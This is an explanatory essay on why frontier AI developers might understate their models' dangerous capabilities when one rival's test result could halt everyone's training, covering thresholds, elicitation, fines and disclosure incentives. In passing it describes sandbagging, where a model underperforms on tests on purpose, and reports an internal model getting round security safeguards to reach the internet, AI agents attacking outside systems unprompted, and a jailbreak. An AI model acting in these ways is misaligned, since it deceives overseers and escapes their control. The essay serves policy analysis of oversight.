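# Why AI developers might understate their models' capabilities when one rival's result could halt everyone

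## How one model's test result could stop everyone's training

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They test new models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping someone develop a biological weapon. Some researchers want a dangerous result at one company to stop training at the others. They reason that rivals build their models in much the same way, so an ability found in one company's model probably exists in the others' models too, or soon will.

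Anyone who enforced such a rule would have to know what each company's models can do, but the companies hold most of that knowledge. This information asymmetry between developers and regulators leaves room for understatement, meaning any report that puts a model's capability below what the developer knows or could readily find out, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A developer that runs a quick, careless test and publishes the low score has understated its model, and so has one that hides a high score. Sandbagging is deliberate understatement, in which the developer or the model itself makes the model underperform on a test.

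### Thresholds, tests and elicitation

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that calls for some action when a model reaches it, such as tighter security, a delayed release or a stop to training. A threshold for biology might be the ability to give an untrained person real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody can responsibly test this directly, so testers use stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory work or harmless tasks that need the same skills, and then judge whether the results add up to the threshold. A crossing is a finding that a particular model has reached the threshold. The company that trained that model is the crossing developer, and the companies whose models have not been found to cross are the other developers.

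The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts to get a model's best performance on a test. Suppose a test has 40 hacking tasks and a threshold of 20 solved, and the model has a 10% chance of solving any given task on a single try. With one try per task, it solves about 4, far below the threshold. With ten independent tries, its chance of solving a task at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^10, or about 65%, so the same model solves about 26 tasks and crosses the threshold. In practice, some tasks will be beyond the model however often it tries, but an attacker who can easily retry is still closer to the ten-try test than to the one-try test.

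An outsider can learn more from a high score than from a low one. A high score shows that the model can solve the tasks, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it poor tools and stopped early.

### Proposals that reach the other developers

A company's own safety policy binds only that company. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a five-step scheme for what other developers should do after one company's model crosses a capability threshold.

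1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. This could be the developer, an outside organisation or both. Testing carries a risk of its own, because a tester who tries to draw out a dangerous behaviour may succeed.
2. Whenever a model fails the tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model). The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research.
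3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The news could come from the crossing developer directly, from a public announcement, or from a third party such as an auditor that works for all of them.
4. During the pause, the crossing developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls. The other developers take corresponding measures where appropriate.
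5. Training resumes only once the models meet certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett suggest that these might sit higher than the level that set off the pause, for instance by requiring a harder and more varied set of tests.

Much of the difficulty comes from what the scheme leaves open. Alaga and Schuett did not say how bad a result must be to count as failing. They wanted a very high bar because a pause is so intrusive, but they also wanted to avoid missing a dangerous model, and these aims conflict. They also did not say how similar two models must be before one model's failure should stop the other. They mentioned architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible yardsticks and left the choice to later research. Because the scheme depends on the word "similar", every failure invites a comparability dispute, an argument over whether one model's result is evidence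 about another developer's model.

The scheme comes in four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers sign a contract with each other and pay penalties if they break it. In the third, a single auditor tests everyone's models and tells all the developers when one fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor best balanced usefulness and feasibility in the near term, with legal requirements to follow eventually. They listed several weaknesses of the voluntary version, including that there is no reliable way to ensure developers comply and that, without an independent tester, developers can run evaluations, intentionally or not, in a way that keeps their models below the threshold. Antitrust law was another obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to stop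 work can look like a cartel.

They acknowledged that the expected benefits are plausible but not yet supported by empirical evidence. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that AI labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This offers only limited support, because the wording leaves unclear whether a detection at one lab should stop the others.

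Under *Article IV* of a draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, countries would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Today's leading models took far more. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead under the supervision of an international body, the ISIA, which would receive the training code before the run began and could ask for copies of the model during training. If its monitoring found worrisome capabilities or behaviours, the ISIA could pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it judged that training could safely proceed.

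A pause could spread from one developer to another if their training runs belong to the same "class". Article IV does not define the term, so the ISIA might apply it to a few closely related runs or to every run above some size, anywhere in the world. The article also keeps information about declared runs confidential unless a run breaks the treaty. A developer might therefore have to stop without learning what another developer's model had done, whereas Coordinated Pausing makes notifying other developers a central step. The treaty relies less on what companies report because the ISIA can examine the models itself, but its inspectors would still have to elicit the models' capabilities well.

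### Developers A, B and C

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each have a training run under way above some size limit. A and B are about level, and C is several months behind. A tests its new model's hacking ability, works hard to elicit it in full, and finds that the model has crossed the threshold.

Under a scale-wide halt, A, B and C must all stop training above the size limit, whether or not B's and C's models can do what A's can. Under a lineage-specific halt, A must stop work on the model that crossed the threshold and on models derived from it, such as fine-tuned versions. B and C may continue training, and A may train a new model that is not derived from the first.

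The lineage-specific halt fails badly if B's model has the same ability and B has not looked hard enough to find it. The scale-wide halt would stop B in that case, but it would also stop C, whose model may be far below the threshold. Coordinated Pausing falls between the two, because B and C would stop only models that resemble A's, and B has a strong incentive to see fewer resemblances than A does.

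If any one of the three companies honestly reports a crossing, a scale-wide halt stops all three, while a lineage-specific halt stops only that company's model and its descendants.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No law, treaty or agreement now in force would halt every developer if one model crossed a capability threshold. But during 2026, more people inside the industry have come to want some way to slow down together.

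In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or name a threshold or trigger.

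In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had attacked outside computer systems without instructions to do so, in what Amodei called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. His plan began with embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Next came common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon publicly agreed that a slower pace was needed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026),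 all four men endorsed slowing down within nine hours.

Agreement on a slower pace does not amount to agreement on a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

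His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, was blunter, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. The essay sets out five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators (which a White House accord has also encouraged), a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier more generally.

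The speed limit is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use that model to improve its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait. Because AI models now help to build the next generation of models, a delay after each one would slow development. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race. Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

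A waiting period of this kind applies to each company's own new models, whatever rivals' tests show. According to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei also sees promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a block appears closer to a lineage-specific halt than to a scale-wide one.

Companies have followed the same pattern. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). No rule required other developers to do the same. In November Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks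 a speed limit*). That threshold concerns the company's pace of research more than one model's test score, so meeting it is only roughly comparable to one model crossing a test threshold. Still, Anthropic alone slowed down, and it presented the delay as a voluntary precaution. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the advance in its Gemini model.

Several critics think all this is far too little. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI may develop, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. By the group's modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week delay to the next model postpones dangerous capabilities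 by two or three days, though Lifland suspects this figure is slightly low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They explain that the delays are small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result is not an independent check on Lifland's.

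Amodei compared the same six weeks with the gap between the leading US companies, which is rarely more than a few months, and called the delay "very substantial." Both views can be right, because a company that slows down alone may give up much of its lead and still barely change when dangerous models arrive. This is one reason critics want everyone to stop together.

Others reject a slower race outright. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to ease off the accelerator. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best safety practice Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". The obstacle to a full stop is political. Scher, Abecassis and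 colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training. They believe their plan would work technically if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

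## What a developer gains and loses by reporting less

A rule that stops everyone depends on reports from companies that would pay for their own candour. In the earlier example, A's model has crossed the hacking threshold, and B, which is about level with A, suspects that its own model could do the same. B can test hard and report what it finds, or it can test lightly and report less. In a simple model, understating pays B when

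**G × D > p × F + R**

- G is the value to the developer of escaping the halt, including sales of its next model and the ground it would otherwise lose to rivals.
- D is how far the lower report cuts the chance that the developer has to stop. If an honest report would bring a 90% chance of a halt and an understated one a 40% chance, D is 0.5.
- p is the chance that someone exposes the understatement.
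- F is the penalty that follows exposure.
- R is the commercial cost of looking weak, which the developer pays whether or not anyone exposes it.

The left side is the expected gain from reporting less, and the right side is the expected cost. The model treats a company as a single person who weighs only money. It leaves out honesty, which surely matters somewhat to people who chose to work on safety testing. It still helps show how large a penalty would have to be to deter underreporting.

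### What a fine has to beat

If G is $1 billion and D is 0.5, understating is worth $500 million to B. These figures are only illustrative, but they are not unreasonably large. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* put a hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion at roughly 31 times Anthropic's annualised July revenue. That implies revenue of about $65 billion a year, so $1 billion is a little under a fifth of one month's sales. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, interviewed a cloud-computing analyst, David Linthicum, who thought OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear that a government order would cost it billions. G could also be smaller. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on the biggest and most capable models is the best sales pitch, and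 a company whose customers do not need the newest model loses less in a halt.

If F is $1 million, B comes out $499 million ahead even if exposure is certain. If F is 3% of a $50 billion turnover, which is $1.5 billion, and R is zero, B breaks even when p is one third. If p is higher than that, B does better by reporting honestly.

The one-third figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If G is more than $3 billion, B gains by understating even when exposure is certain. If looking weak would cost B $300 million, a 13% chance of exposure is enough to deter it. The calculation also assumes that B keeps what it gained, which fits a case where the truth comes out after months of extra training. If regulators catch B at once and impose the halt anyway, B loses the gain as well as paying the fine, and the balance point falls from a third to a quarter. If detection were both certain and immediate,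 even the $1 million fine would be enough to deter B, because it would gain nothing by understating.

### The largest fines the law allows

None of the three main laws on frontier AI imposes a scale-wide halt, but they show what a false or incomplete report costs now. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*. At these maximums, California would need to prove 500 violations to cancel a gain of $500 million, and New York would need to prove 168.

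New York's legislators originally set the figures at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original amounts would not have changed the result, since $30 million is 6% of the gain.

Even these fines would not cover every understatement. SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* describes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If B did little testing and sincerely believed the low score, it might owe nothing.

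The EU AI Act is much tougher. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do this if the provider supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. This applies to negligence as well as intent, so a careless report could also lead to a fine.

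Even so, 3% is the maximum. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the offence and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. The fine is also based on the previous financial year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company may be much less than the sales it is trying to protect. Smaller developers are harder to deter. Even if exposure is certain, a 3% fine can match a $500 million gain only if the developer's turnover is at least $16.7 billion.

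### When a capability report matters

D changes over the life of a halt. Before anyone has reported a crossing, a developer's own report could be the one that stops everybody. Suppose B finds that its model has crossed and estimates an 80% chance that another company will report a crossing within the same few months. Under a scale-wide halt, silence cuts B's chance of having to stop from 100% to 80%, so D is 0.2. Under a lineage-specific halt, other companies' results do not affect B, so D is close to 1. A close race therefore weakens the motive to hide a crossing under a scale-wide halt. A developer far ahead of the field has a D close to 1 under both rules, because nobody else will set off the halt soon if it stays silent.

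D is large again when someone has to decide how far the halt extends. Under Coordinated Pausing, B's test scores become evidence about whether its model is "similar" enough to have to pause. A low score could let B keep training while A is paused, which raises G along with D. p probably rises too, since A and the regulators both have good reason to examine B closely.

Developers also have a reason to understate their models' capabilities when they seek an exemption from a halt or permission to restart. If a regulator releases any developer that can show its model is well below the threshold, a low score gives that developer a head start on every company still waiting. Even a developer that reported honestly at the start might understate at this stage, because the benefit of resuming early now depends on whether its rivals can resume too.

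A rule based on training size alone removes this incentive, because D is zero for every capability report. Under the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 operations, for example, a model's hacking score does not affect whether a larger run can go ahead, though it would still matter for the smaller runs that the treaty's inspectors supervise. With a scale-wide halt triggered by a crossing, D for capability reports is positive until someone reports a crossing. It then drops to zero for the other developers, unless someone grants exemptions.

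Under a size limit, developers could then misreport training compute as well, and a small error could decide whether a run is permitted. A company that used 1.2 × 10^24 operations and reported 0.9 × 10^24 would understate its compute by a quarter and make a banned run appear permitted. In a June 2026 post quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

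The other developers, B and C, could also contest the finding that triggered the halt, arguing that A's testers made a mistake or that the ability they found is harmless. If the finding is overturned, both escape the scale-wide halt, which they could not do by understating their own models once it had begun.

### The leader, the near rival and the follower

So far G has been a single number, but it depends on where a developer stands in the race and on who else has to stop.

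B, the near rival, probably has the strongest motive to understate. If it can keep training while A is frozen, it takes the lead. Suppose that lead is worth $2 billion and D is 0.5, so B's expected gain is $1 billion. If B's turnover is $20 billion, the largest EU fine is $600 million, which is less than the expected gain even if B is certain to be exposed.

If C's model really is far below the threshold, an honest report serves C nearly as well as a false one, so D is small. But C may lose a lot from a scale-wide halt, which would freeze the gap between it and the leaders for as long as the halt lasts, and its best hope is an exemption. B's understated scores could look just like C's honest ones, and a regulator that cannot tell them apart must exempt both or neither. B's understatement can therefore deprive C of an exemption it deserves, which gives C an interest in strict outside testing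 of everyone's models, including its own.

For A, G depends on the kind of halt. Under a lineage-specific halt, only A loses its best model and B passes it, so G is large. Under a scale-wide halt, all three stop with A still selling the best model on the market, so G might even be negative. If A expects to be $200 million better off with everyone frozen than with everyone racing, the left side of the inequality is below zero, and A does best to report its crossing in full even without a fine.

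Critics suspect something like this of Anthropic. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, noted that soon after investors valued the company at $965 billion, it called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company asking for a slower race is the one winning it. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that if they did not, their call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to protect established companies from competitors. Amodei did write that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

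The record since then does not fit the suspicion very well. Anthropic has delayed its own next model without any rule binding its rivals, and Amodei has opposed halting development altogether, which is an unlikely position for a leader hoping a halt would keep it in first place. A halt that covered only some countries would also eventually stop favouring the leader. Amodei warned that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian regimes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

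### Overstating a rival's model

A developer can also gain by making a rival's model look more dangerous than it is. Under a lineage-specific halt, B would like regulators to take the most alarming view of A's results. Under a scale-wide halt, a halt over A's results would stop B as well, so the motive mostly disappears, except for a leading developer that wants the freeze.

A warning from another company can quickly lead to a government order, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, though no halt rule was involved. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell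 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and then barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

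Amazon had conflicting interests because it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells rival models. One analyst told Roytburg that Amazon was losing the AI race and would not be hurt much by a setback to the leader. This does not show that Amazon exaggerated. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, and that he was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's.

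Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Anthropic may well have been right, but any company under an order that covers only its own models would want to say that its rivals can do the same, and a regulator would need to test the rivals' models to check the claim.

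### Customers, investors, recruits and staff

Several forces push developers towards full disclosure, and for some capabilities they may well be stronger than the fines.

Customers want capable models, and there is direct evidence that sellers of AI systems treat disclosure as a chance to look good. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 vendors and officials and on 39 completed FactSheets, forms on which vendors answer 23 questions about AI systems they sell to American local governments. Vendors often saw the forms as marketing tools or as low-risk obligations, and they held back detail, partly because of legal risk and competition. The vendors were small firms whose products have little to do with dangerous capabilities, so the study is better evidence of how companies generally sell than of how a frontier developer would behave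 near a threshold.

Anthropic's conduct is a closer comparison. It repeatedly said that its Mythos models had superhuman hacking skills and were too dangerous for general release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic also published detailed test results and reported a leap in hacking ability before releasing the first of these models. This is strong evidence that a developer will sometimes advertise a dangerous ability. But Anthropic did so when no rule tied such a result to a halt, and before the June order gave other companies a reason to be quieter. Linthicum spoke of a "chilling effect" on research.

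How much a developer loses by looking weak also depends on the ability in question. Skill at finding software flaws is close to skill at writing good software, which customers pay for. Few customers pay for help building a pathogen, so for biological weapons R may be close to zero, and a developer could report a low score and lose few sales, if any.

Investors add to the pressure, and the sums are larger. US securities law forbids a listed company to mislead investors about matters important to the value of its shares, and shareholders can sue. For a company worth $965 billion, a 1% fall in value is almost $10 billion, about 20 times the gain in the worked example. A company that told investors its model was the best at hacking and told a regulator that it was mediocre would create evidence against itself. Morningstar's analyst advised investors to look in Anthropic's listing documents for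 safety incidents, testing and monitoring.

But investors also raise G, because a halt would lower the share price too. Roytburg's article was about this worry that the government could switch off a company's main product overnight. Securities law also does little to discourage weak tests that are described honestly, because a company that says it ran 40 tasks once each and gives the score has told investors nothing false.

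Researchers like to work on the strongest models, so a developer that publicly plays down its own may also find it harder to hire them. This effect is hard to measure, and a developer that understates its models only in a confidential report to a regulator avoids most of it.

Employees who speak out affect p. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 prohibits developers from stopping covered employees from disclosing information when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking the law. Some employees have already spoken up. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that one Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that the labs are "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

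The chance that a hidden result gets out rises with the number of people who know about it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, which is above the one-third needed for the EU fine to deter in the example. If only ten people know, the chance is under 10%. If nobody ran the demanding test, there is no hidden result to reveal, although an employee could still complain that the testing was poor.

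### Speaking to two audiences at once

A developer wants customers to think its model is strong and regulators to think it is weak. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) covers this kind of problem. "Cheap talk" means claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. One example is a firm that always wants bond-raters to believe its profits are high and its union to believe they are low, so neither has reason to believe what the firm says in private. If the firm must say the same thing to both in public, a lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, so its claim may become believable. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

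In their model, the speaker knows which of two states is true, and each audience chooses an action based on what it believes. A public claim is credible if, in each state, the speaker does at least as well by telling both audiences the truth as by lying to both. For an AI developer, the two states could be having a strong model, above the threshold, or a weak one, below it. Suppose a developer with a strong model gains $700 million if customers believe the model is strong. A developer with a weak model would gain only $300 million from the same belief, because customers would soon notice that the model is weak. Whether a public claim is credible then depends on how much the developer expects to lose if regulators also believe the model is strong.

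| Expected loss from a halt | Developer with a strong model | Developer with a weak model | Are public claims credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | tells the truth | claims to be strong | No |
| $500 million | tells the truth | tells the truth | Yes |
| $1 billion | claims to be weak | tells the truth | No |

With these numbers, public claims are credible when the expected loss is between $300 million and $700 million. Below that range, weak developers exaggerate their models' capabilities, and above it, strong developers understate theirs. A harsher halt can therefore make public claims about capability less informative, even if a lighter one had kept developers honest.

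A developer's wish to impress customers and its wish to reassure regulators restrain each other only if both audiences receive the same claim. Customers don't see confidential reports to regulators, so a developer can advertise strength in public and report weakness in private. Several laws provide for such reports, with good reason, to protect security and trade secrets. The same problem arises when customers and regulators care about different capabilities. A developer can tell everyone that its model is excellent at coding and poor at biology, and customers won't mind.

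Publicity can also do harm. Farrell and Gibbons describe a case they call subversion, in which a speaker who would be honest with one audience in private stops being honest when a second is listening. Their example is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the subject will read it. A developer that would tell an auditor about a worrying result might say less if the auditor had to publish it. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about company governance, where pressure to disclose publicly could discourage developers from looking too closely at their own practices.

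Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran an experiment in which one player sent messages to one or more others. Players passed on more information in games where the theory allows truthful messages, and adding a second audience changed what the sender communicated. But these players had much less at stake than a company facing a halt, and the theory leaves out reputation, which matters a great deal to companies that publish a new model every few months.

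### Are the incentives to mislead weak?

Charnock and colleagues considered the reports that developers write about models they use internally, for instance to automate AI research. They concluded that developers "face only weak incentives to mislead" in these reports, because SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risks of internal use. The documents form a written record that regulators and others can consult if a company's safety claims later prove incomplete or misleading. Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers want to reassure policymakers, and that disclosure builds trust.

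The argument is reasonable for the reports it addressed. They set off no automatic halt, so D is close to zero, and a small fine plus some embarrassment might well be enough to keep developers honest. The argument does not apply to a rule under which a single report could stop a company's training, because G × D could then be hundreds of millions of dollars, while California could still recover at most $1 million for a false statement.

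The written record raises p only if someone can compare it with the truth. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. They note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. Such access would raise p far more than a published framework does.

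*AI Sandbagging*, a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, observes that developers may have incentives for an evaluation to come out low. A developer with such an incentive can understate its model's capabilities without writing anything false. It can run a modest test, describe the test accurately and report the score, and nothing in the written record will contradict its report.

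## The forms understatement takes, from light testing to deception

Several other kinds of understatement fall between accurately describing a modest test and training a model to fail. They are hard to recognise because a careful company could write the same report for honest reasons. Often a regulator can tell the cases apart only with further records, such as the date the company chose its tests or a log of how much computing each attempt used.

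### Skipping a test, or testing a weaker model

Not testing for an ability takes the least intent, because it can happen through neglect. The company leaves the ability out of its report, or states that the new model is so close to its predecessor that the earlier tests still apply. That claim may well be true. A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested would learn little by repeating every test. It helps to have a record of who decided to skip the test, when and why. A decision made before the model's first results looks like ordinary policy, but one made just after its coding scores jumped looks worse, particularly if the company had tested its earlier models for hacking.

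A weak first test can have the same effect as no test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' safety policies, quotes one policy under which in-depth testing starts only if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The policy reserves further training and tools for the in-depth stage, so a model that does badly in the preliminary tests never gets the additions most likely to raise its score. The review gave this policy only 50% for justifying its elicitation, because the policy lists methods without showing that they match what an attacker would try. Staged testing does save effort on models that are plainly weak.

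In other cases the company runs the full tests on a weaker version of the model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and outside testers may receive an early one because they need time to work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A report based only on the earlier checkpoint would have been accurate about that version but would have missed this result.

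A model with its safeguards on is weaker in a different way, because it may fail a dangerous test by refusing. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, results from such models alone make them look less dangerous than they might be after a jailbreak. Customers get the model with safeguards, so a company can honestly think those results are the ones that matter. But safeguards can fail within days of release, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for publishing results both with and without safeguards. To catch either kind of substitution, a regulator needs to know exactly which copy the company tested, which copy it released, and how many failures were refusals.

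### Elicitation as hidden effort

Low elicitation effort is the hardest form of understatement to judge. Economists call it hidden action when one party depends on effort it cannot see, as an insurer depends on how carefully its customers drive. A regulator likewise depends on how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's capabilities, but the developer's report, which lists the methods and a score, reads much the same whether the team spent three days or three months.

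Effort also costs money, and the cost climbs steeply. Effort is often measured by the token budget, the number of word fragments a model may read and write during one attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, and the last takes 25 million. Everyone has to stop somewhere, so a developer that stops early appears to be saving money.

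The savings are small by a frontier company's standards. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its hacking suite would therefore cost about $3,600, and at most about $21,000. Staff time, custom tools and further training surely cost more. But for a developer facing a halt, the largest expected cost of trying harder comes from the risk of finding a crossing. B, in the earlier example, valued escaping a halt at $1 billion, so another round of elicitation with a 10% chance of turning a "below" into a crossing would have an expected cost to B of $100 million, on top of the testing budget.

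If a developer says it limited testing to save money, a regulator can check that claim against the developer's own logs. Irregular's measure of cost per success divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. It starts high because small budgets produce few successes, then falls, and eventually rises again as extra tokens go to hopeless attempts. A developer that stopped while its cost per success was still falling did not stop because further testing was inefficient. The regulator can also compare the testing effort with the effort behind the scores the company advertises. If engineers gave the model 100 million tokens per task for a coding benchmark and 2 million for a hacking test, the company should be able to explain the difference.

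Apparent signs of light testing sometimes have an innocent explanation. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A much larger token budget barely improved its success rate, so the model may have been using up tokens without getting anywhere. An outsider who saw only the 81% figure would have wrongly suspected that the model had been cut off too soon.

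### How far scores rise

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison. On five tests outside hacking, they gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models larger budgets than testers normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the attempts, the models were told whether each answer was right. The gains below are averages in percentage points, and they overlap, so they can't be added together.

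| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
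| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

On HealthBench, more tokens barely helped, but more attempts helped a lot. A developer could therefore show that one kind of effort had stopped helping without having tried another. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The gains from repeated answers depend on how success is counted. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any answer was right, and solve rates on most tests fell when they counted only the first or last answer. Counting any success is reasonable for hacking, because an intruder can see whether the break-in worked. But a novice who asks for help with a pathogen and gets ten different answers may not know which to believe.

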